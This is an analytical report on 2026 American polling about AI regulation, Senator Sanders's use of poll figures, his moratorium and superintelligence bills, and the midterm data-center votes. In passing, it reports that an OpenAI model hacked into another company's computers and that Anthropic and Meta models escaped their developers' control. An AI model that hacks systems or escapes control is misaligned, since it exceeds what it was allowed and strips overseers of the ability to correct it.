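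Change Research stated the downside of regulation more bluntly when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. Republicans were less keen, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. In March 2025 the firm had found a similar majority for regulation even if it made American companies less competitive. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so they cared about the race but ranked it below regulation.

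Many people don't believe the United States has a lead to lose, which weakens the China question. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. To someone who believes China is already ahead, the risk of losing the lead is no reason to oppose rules. A better question would describe a concrete loss, such as China getting a powerful cyberweapon first.

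The China argument could matter most to older people. In the same Pew survey, 56% of those aged 65 and older considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 26% of adults under 30. Older people were also the most likely to say "too fast" in the May poll, at 79%. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, about a third of people in this age group would both say AI is moving too fast and consider it important for the United States to lead. A campaign on either side could appeal to them.

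Small changes to the answer options can affect poll results as much as mentioning China. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a July 2024 AI Policy Institute poll in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option involved keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters worried about China could choose it for that reason. Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* cites a less lopsided result, in which 50% chose strict safety measures and 23% chose outpacing China.

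### Lost growth and slower medical progress

*Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, reports that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove that their AI systems are safe before releasing them, but only 57% wanted more government oversight even if AI progress slowed. The mention of slower progress may not explain the whole 22-point gap. The second question was about government oversight in general, which people may like less than proof of safety, and respondents had to choose between two statements.

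Slower medical progress is the drawback most likely to change people's minds, since medical research is the use of AI about which Americans are most hopeful. In July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults, giving them a short briefing and arguments from both sides before asking about specific rules. In its questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2025), the program told them that AI could bring new drugs, earlier detection of tumors and trillions of dollars in economic growth, but also that some AI programs had given incorrect information, made flawed decisions or treated some groups unfairly.

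The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes overwhelming support in both parties for proposed AI rules and for an international treaty. One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example in healthcare or hiring, to pass a government test. Support was high even though between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would hurt innovation.

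This is better evidence than a one-line question because people had heard the case against the rules and many had found it persuasive. But hearing that AI may produce new drugs is different from hearing that a particular rule would delay them by two years. The program also didn't ask a second group the same questions without the briefing, so its results can't show how many people changed their minds because of the arguments.

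A pollster could measure how drawbacks affect support for a safety rule by splitting a sample at random into four groups and asking all of them about the same rule. One group would see only the rule, and each of the others would also see one drawback: a lost lead over China, lower wages or a delay to new medicines. Any large differences in support would then come from the drawbacks.

### Do advocacy groups get different answers?

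Many of these polls come from groups that want stricter rules, so their results deserve some suspicion. The table compares them with polls on similar questions by organizations that don't campaign on AI. It also includes an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants limits on the most powerful AI.

| Subject | Pollster or sponsor | Campaigns for stricter AI rules? | Result |
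|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | No | 86% for, 9% against |
| Safety standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Yes | 78% for, 8% for no regulation |
| Rules or oversight, even if AI develops more slowly | Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | No | 80% for, 9% for speed |
| Rules or oversight, even if AI develops more slowly | Demand Progress, October 2025 | Yes | 57% for |
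| Stop or pause | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | No | 30%, with slowing down as another option |
| Stop or pause | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Yes | 64% for |

The campaigners found less support than the other pollsters on the first two subjects. A campaigning group got a much higher figure only on a pause, and much of that gap is probably because Quinnipiac also offered respondents a slowdown. The sponsor's name is therefore a poor guide to whether a figure is too high, and the answer options matter more.

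Sponsors choose those options, though, and they also choose what people read first. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), the question about proving safety comes right after one about whether people could soon use AI dangerously, whose examples include chemical weapons and blackmail. People who had just read about chemical weapons would be more likely to want proof of safety. The AI Policy Institute's description of safety standards included preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while its description of no regulation put all the responsibility on users. Neither description included a drawback of the standards.

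Campaigners also choose which polls to publicize. Public Citizen opens its memo by claiming that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment, and lists dozens of results in favor of regulation. The polls it lists are much better evidence of support for regulation than of opposition to development. The memo doesn't mention a weaker result from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos, which found in June 2025 that only a plurality preferred greater regulation of AI and other advanced technologies (Smeltz and El Baz, *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*).

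### Are these firm preferences?

The best argument that these views are firm is that people have given the same answer so often. Pollsters with different methods and interests have asked about rules that would mean slower development or a Chinese lead, and majorities have accepted the tradeoff each time. The results are also fairly stable. In a January 2025 AI Policy Institute poll, reported in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% chose mandatory safety measures and 7% chose no regulation. Seventeen months later, with the measures described slightly differently, the figures were 78% and 8%.

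Voters' choices were also consistent. They preferred standards to a ban and a ban to no rules, as one would expect from people who want AI to continue under supervision. People answering at random or agreeing with whatever the pollster proposed would be unlikely to produce such a clear order. In the Maryland survey, support also held up after respondents heard opposing arguments that most of them found convincing.

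The best case that these preferences are weak starts with how much support varies with the question. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support for the same data center ban fell by a third when the alternative was more attractive. Few people have had reason to think about "independent safety standards", and someone who first considers a policy during a survey may well change their mind when a company, a union or a president tells them what it would do.

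Many also doubt the institutions that would carry out the policy. In the Fox News poll in May, 54% of voters said the technology industry has a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government. Labow reports that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more. A voter who wants AI slowed but trusts neither party to do it has little reason to choose a candidate based on the issue.

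The two cases are compatible because one concerns general preferences and the other concerns specific policies. The preference for rules over no rules, and for slower development over faster, looks firm enough that a new argument about China would be unlikely to reverse it. Support for a particular pause, ban or agency is much less firm. Even the general preference has been tested only mildly, since most people would hardly notice slower AI development. Nobody in these polls had to choose between a safety rule and a lower electricity bill, a tool they use at work or a drug that a relative is waiting for.

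## How Bernie Sanders and others in Washington used the polls

By 20 May 2026, eight days after YouGov published its results, Senator Bernie Sanders had posted three polling figures on X and urged Congress to regulate AI. One figure, that 70% of Americans believe AI is moving too fast, is close to the Economist/YouGov poll's 71% but may come from another poll. By late summer Sanders was basing his case mainly on security incidents, and had moved from proposing a halt to new data centers to proposing a ban on superintelligence. In November's midterm elections, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot contest, but in one post-election poll only 1% said AI had driven their vote.

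### Where Sanders's three figures came from

Sanders, an independent from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, wrote in a post that Congress should listen to the American people, not just the billionaires promoting AI. Digital Today's *Sanders says 97 percent of Americans want AI regulation* dates BeInCrypto's report of the post to 20 May. The table lists each figure next to the closest survey result.

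| Sanders's claim | Closest survey result | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% believe AI is moving too fast | 71% in the Economist/YouGov poll of 9–11 May | One point |
| 97% say AI safety should be regulated | 97% in a Gallup survey of April–May 2025 | The survey was a year old and probably counted people who would let companies write the rules |
| 77% think entire industries will be eliminated | 77% in a Blue Rose Research survey of March | Blue Rose measured concern, not expectation |

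The 70% figure is the hardest to trace. BeInCrypto credits "Semafor and Gallup surveys" for the first two figures. The 97% does come from Gallup, so the 70% presumably comes from Semafor, a news outlet. Semafor may have run its own survey, but it also reports other organizations' polls, as it did with Groundwork Collaborative's survey of workers.

The Economist/YouGov poll is the closest match in percentage and date. Axios had rounded its 71% to "over 70%" on 17 May, which someone could easily have copied as 70%. Pew, Fox News and Politico had all published lower figures earlier in the year. However, BeInCrypto mentions neither YouGov nor *The Economist*, and the 77% appears to come from Blue Rose. If Semafor was reporting on Blue Rose's research, the 70% could be a Blue Rose figure too. The Economist/YouGov poll is therefore a plausible source of the 70%, but the credits don't confirm it.

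The claim is fair whichever poll it came from, although it is at the high end. Most other pollsters found that 59% to 65% of people thought AI was moving too fast.

The 77% figure is more misleading, because Blue Rose asked how *concerned* people were about AI eliminating industries faster than new ones appear, not whether they expected it. Digital Today's summary of the post, that 77% "worry" that AI could eliminate industries, is closer to Blue Rose's finding than the wording BeInCrypto quotes from Sanders.

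Sanders had better evidence for regulation than the 97% figure. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and Sanders had already cited that result in a newspaper article.

### From poll numbers to a data center moratorium

Sanders's article in *The Wall Street Journal*, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, argued for the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which he introduced in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The bill would stop construction of new AI data centers nationwide until strong national safeguards were in place. The article opened with the 74% result and four others from Quinnipiac's poll: 55% think AI will do more harm than good, 70% think it will lead to fewer jobs, 65% oppose a data center in their community, and only 5% think the people and organizations leading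 AI development represent their interests.

All five figures are correct, but two are missing context. Quinnipiac's 55% referred to harm in people's own daily lives, not harm in general. The 5% sounds as if the other 95% feel unrepresented, but 46% had said they didn't know enough to answer.

None of the five results measured support for a national moratorium. The closest was the 65% who didn't want a data center nearby, but they may be happy for another town to have one. Support for something like Sanders's bill was easier to demonstrate by October, when Ipsos found that most people opposed building more data centers anywhere in the United States.

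Sanders also proposed the moratorium on data centers as a response to problems that have little to do with the buildings themselves. He wrote that it would give the country time to protect privacy and democracy, make AI safe and share its economic gains. A moratorium would slow AI companies somewhat, because they need more computing power to train and run larger models. But they could still improve their software, use the data centers they already had or build abroad. A moratorium would do more for people worried about electricity bills than for people worried about AI companions, which the article also discussed.

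### The letter and the superintelligence bill

On 10 August Sanders wrote to Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to pause AI development. The letter doesn't mention any polls. Sanders (2026) begins with news that AI had been used to create new viruses, and with the July incident in which an OpenAI model hacked into another company's computers. Anthropic and Meta had since reported that their models had escaped their control.

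The letter then quotes the companies' earlier promises. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause or delay its models if their growth outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk the company couldn't reduce, and OpenAI said it would halt development if capabilities became "critical" before strong safeguards were ready. Sanders said AI had now reached that point.

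This argument is stronger than a poll when the audience is chief executives, who made the promises and don't answer to voters. Its weakness is that each promise has a condition, and the company largely decides for itself whether the condition applies. Meta could accept that a break-in was serious and still conclude that it could reduce the risk.

Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) described Sanders's letter as an escalation before the elections and reported that his approach was shaping how some candidates talked about AI. Sanders ended the letter by warning that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies didn't.

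In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill on AI. According to Common Dreams, it would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligent programs, meaning those that could surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. If a program has to meet both conditions, one that outperformed people but didn't resist being shut down might remain legal. The bill's full text wasn't available when they announced it.

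Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. The announcement again cited the July attack on Hugging Face. The following week, Data for Progress published its poll showing majority support for the bill. In posts that week, Sanders cited warnings from AI researchers, including one who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives.

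Sanders may have changed his argument because polls are poor evidence of urgency. About as many people said AI was moving too fast in February as in September, so the figure gave Congress no reason to act in any particular month, but a break-in did. Axios still linked the bill to public opinion, and concluded that Sanders believed there was an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

That audience includes groups with different aims. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a protest in San Francisco where AI safety campaigners were excited to have Sanders on their side, although leftists and safety advocates haven't always got along. The organizer left out the details of how a pause would work, which helped bring together a larger coalition. About 200 people came, compared with about 25 at earlier AI safety protests in the country. People who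 disagree on the details can likewise agree that AI is moving "too fast", but a bill would have to settle those details.

### The argument about China

Two Democratic senators attacked the data center bill over competition with China. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania called it "China First" in a post on X, and Mark Warner of Virginia called it "idiocy" at an Axios event and warned that it would let China pull ahead.

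The objection is strongest against that first bill, which would bind only the United States. Chinese companies could keep building data centers while American ones waited for Congress to agree on safeguards, which can take years.

Sanders replies that the risks call for cooperation with China instead of a race. The September bill would direct the federal government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide. Cooperation would answer Warner's point if China agreed and each country could check that the other was complying. But the domestic pause, as Common Dreams describes it, would depend only on a new American regulator, so American companies could still be waiting while negotiations with China made no progress.

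The senators differ on this because they disagree about which danger is greater. Fetterman and Warner treat a Chinese lead as the main danger. Sanders thinks that nobody can control the most advanced systems, in which case there is little benefit in being first to build one. Someone could also agree with Sanders about superintelligence and with Warner about data centers, because an ordinary data center may be running only low-risk software, such as a customer service chatbot.

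The division crosses party lines. The AP reporters Ortutay and Sanders write that President Trump also opposed slowing AI down because of China, while Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon both campaigned against data centers.

### Why a large majority may have little influence

Salience is how much an issue sways people's votes. An opinion can be very common but have low salience if people rarely choose a candidate because of it.

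For example, suppose 700 of 1,000 voters think AI is moving too fast, but only ten vote on the basis of AI. If all ten want it slowed and would otherwise have voted for the other side, a candidate who promises to slow it gains ten votes and the opponent loses ten. That changes the margin by 20 votes, or two percentage points, which could decide a close race. But if eight of the ten would have backed that candidate anyway, the margin changes by only four votes. The other 690 voters who think AI is moving too fast vote on other issues, so their views on AI don't affect the result.

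The May Economist/YouGov poll can't show how AI ranks among Americans' concerns, because AI wasn't on its list of most important issues. Some people concerned about AI may have chosen one of the two most common answers, inflation and jobs. Someone afraid of losing work to AI could have chosen jobs, and someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity bills could have chosen inflation.

A question that allows one answer records only people's first choice. YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* explains that until June 2025 its respondents first rated the importance of each issue separately. Adding AI to that version could have shown how many people considered AI very important, even if almost all of them put prices first.

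Other pollsters did include AI. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 8,559 people about 39 issues in January, and AI ranked 29th, though its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the past year. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that a growing number of Americans wanted the president and Congress to prioritize AI, but it still ranked behind inflation and the economy. In the same survey, 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up from 60% in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Those wanting more included 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans.

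Even voters who care about AI need a reason to think one party would handle it better, and 39% of respondents in AP-NORC's September poll trusted neither party on the issue. Labow reports that Democrats led Republicans by two points in that poll, but the margin of error was nearly four points, so neither party was clearly ahead. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a *New York Times*/Siena poll from earlier in the month in which Republicans had a small edge.

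Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, while 67% disapproved. His approval rating as president was just 36% in YouGov's May poll, so much of the disapproval may be of Trump in general.

### AI in the November midterms

On election day, *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) called the midterms the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race. The results looked contradictory. The table combines *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) and *AP Voter Poll* (PBS News, 2026).

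| Evidence | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, reported by Mills | What drove people's vote | AI 1%, the lowest of all the options |
| AP Voter Poll, reported by PBS News | Most important issue facing the country | The economy about 40%, the state of democracy about 30% |
| Exit polls by CBS News | Whether data centers were a factor | A major factor for over half of voters |
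| Local ballot measures, reported by Mills | Votes for or against data center development | The side opposing development won 40 of 41 |

The 1% and the "over half" are compatible because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. Someone who considered both prices and data centers would probably have given Cygnal prices as the reason. The two polls also asked about different things, since people can object to a data center without thinking of it as an AI issue.

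The exit polls don't show that data centers changed many votes. CBS News reports that opposition to local data centers benefited Democrats, because most voters who opposed one backed Democratic candidates. But big majorities of all voters were opposed, and Democrats did well enough to win control of Congress, so most opponents could have voted Democratic even if the issue hadn't changed anyone's mind. Most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republicans.

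Ballot measures avoid the problem of salience because voters decide one question without weighing it against inflation or abortion. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also covered other developments. Nathaniel Persily, the Stanford law professor, saw little difference between how Democrats and Republicans voted in the places that passed restrictions.

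These 41 contests aren't a representative sample of the country, because communities usually hold such votes where a project is planned or residents have already organized against one. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned against treating some of the opposition as a national mandate, since parts of the country want the economic development.

Mamo noted that two governors, the Republican Greg Abbott in Texas and the Democrat Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure but hadn't seen either governor's internal polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the shift evidently didn't decide either race by itself. In Michigan, William Lawrence won a Democratic House primary partly by appealing to fears about data centers, according to Common Dreams, and then called for a pause on both data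 centers and AI models.

Voters' complaints were often broader than any of these policies. Mamo said the people he heard from felt that the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about one specific thing with AI. In focus groups run by Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where nobody works. When told that data centers support services such as Netflix and GPS, some replied that those services already worked fine.

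The technology industry was also trying to influence candidates. Leading the Future, a political network funded by technology investors and an OpenAI co-founder, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, and its groups supported candidates from both parties. In his *Wall Street Journal* article, Sanders blamed Congress's failure to regulate AI on industry spending, which he put at more than $185 million. Another explanation is that AI is a low priority for voters. The two reinforce each other, because a politician may lose very few votes by ignoring the public's view of AI but may face millions of dollars in hostile advertising for ignoring the industry's.

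### Did public opinion move federal policy?

In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

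The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump, followed on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord is easy to confuse with Sanders's bill because of its name, but the law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, whereas Sanders wants to ban only systems smarter than any human.

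Trump's statements on AI shifted during the same months. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

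Public opinion changed too little to easily explain these steps. The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was about the same in late May, late July (when YouGov found 63%) and late September. A steady majority can't by itself explain why the White House acted in June and September rather than the previous winter.

Security incidents explain the September accord better than the June order. The order came before the Hugging Face attack in July, so the attack can't have prompted it. The accord came after the attack and after several companies had disclosed break-ins by their models. The incidents therefore probably influenced the accord, but the timing doesn't prove they caused it, since technology leaders were also calling for a slowdown in September.

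Public concern could have mattered more as the election approached, even if it hadn't grown. Trump spoke of guardrails around election day, then rejected robust regulation two weeks later. He may have softened his position for voters and then hardened it again, or he may have been speaking differently to American reporters and to foreign leaders. Both explanations fit his statements equally well. Trump himself cited China, not the polls, as his reason for resisting a slowdown.

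The content of the policies also suggests that public opinion had limited influence. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. The accord provides for auditors and safety teams, which most people would probably welcome, but doesn't require any company to slow down.

Public opinion affected local policy more directly, since residents could vote on data centers themselves. The 27 measures that passed in November are the clearest case in 2026 of public opposition becoming policy, although they regulate construction and leave the pace of AI research to AI companies and Washington.
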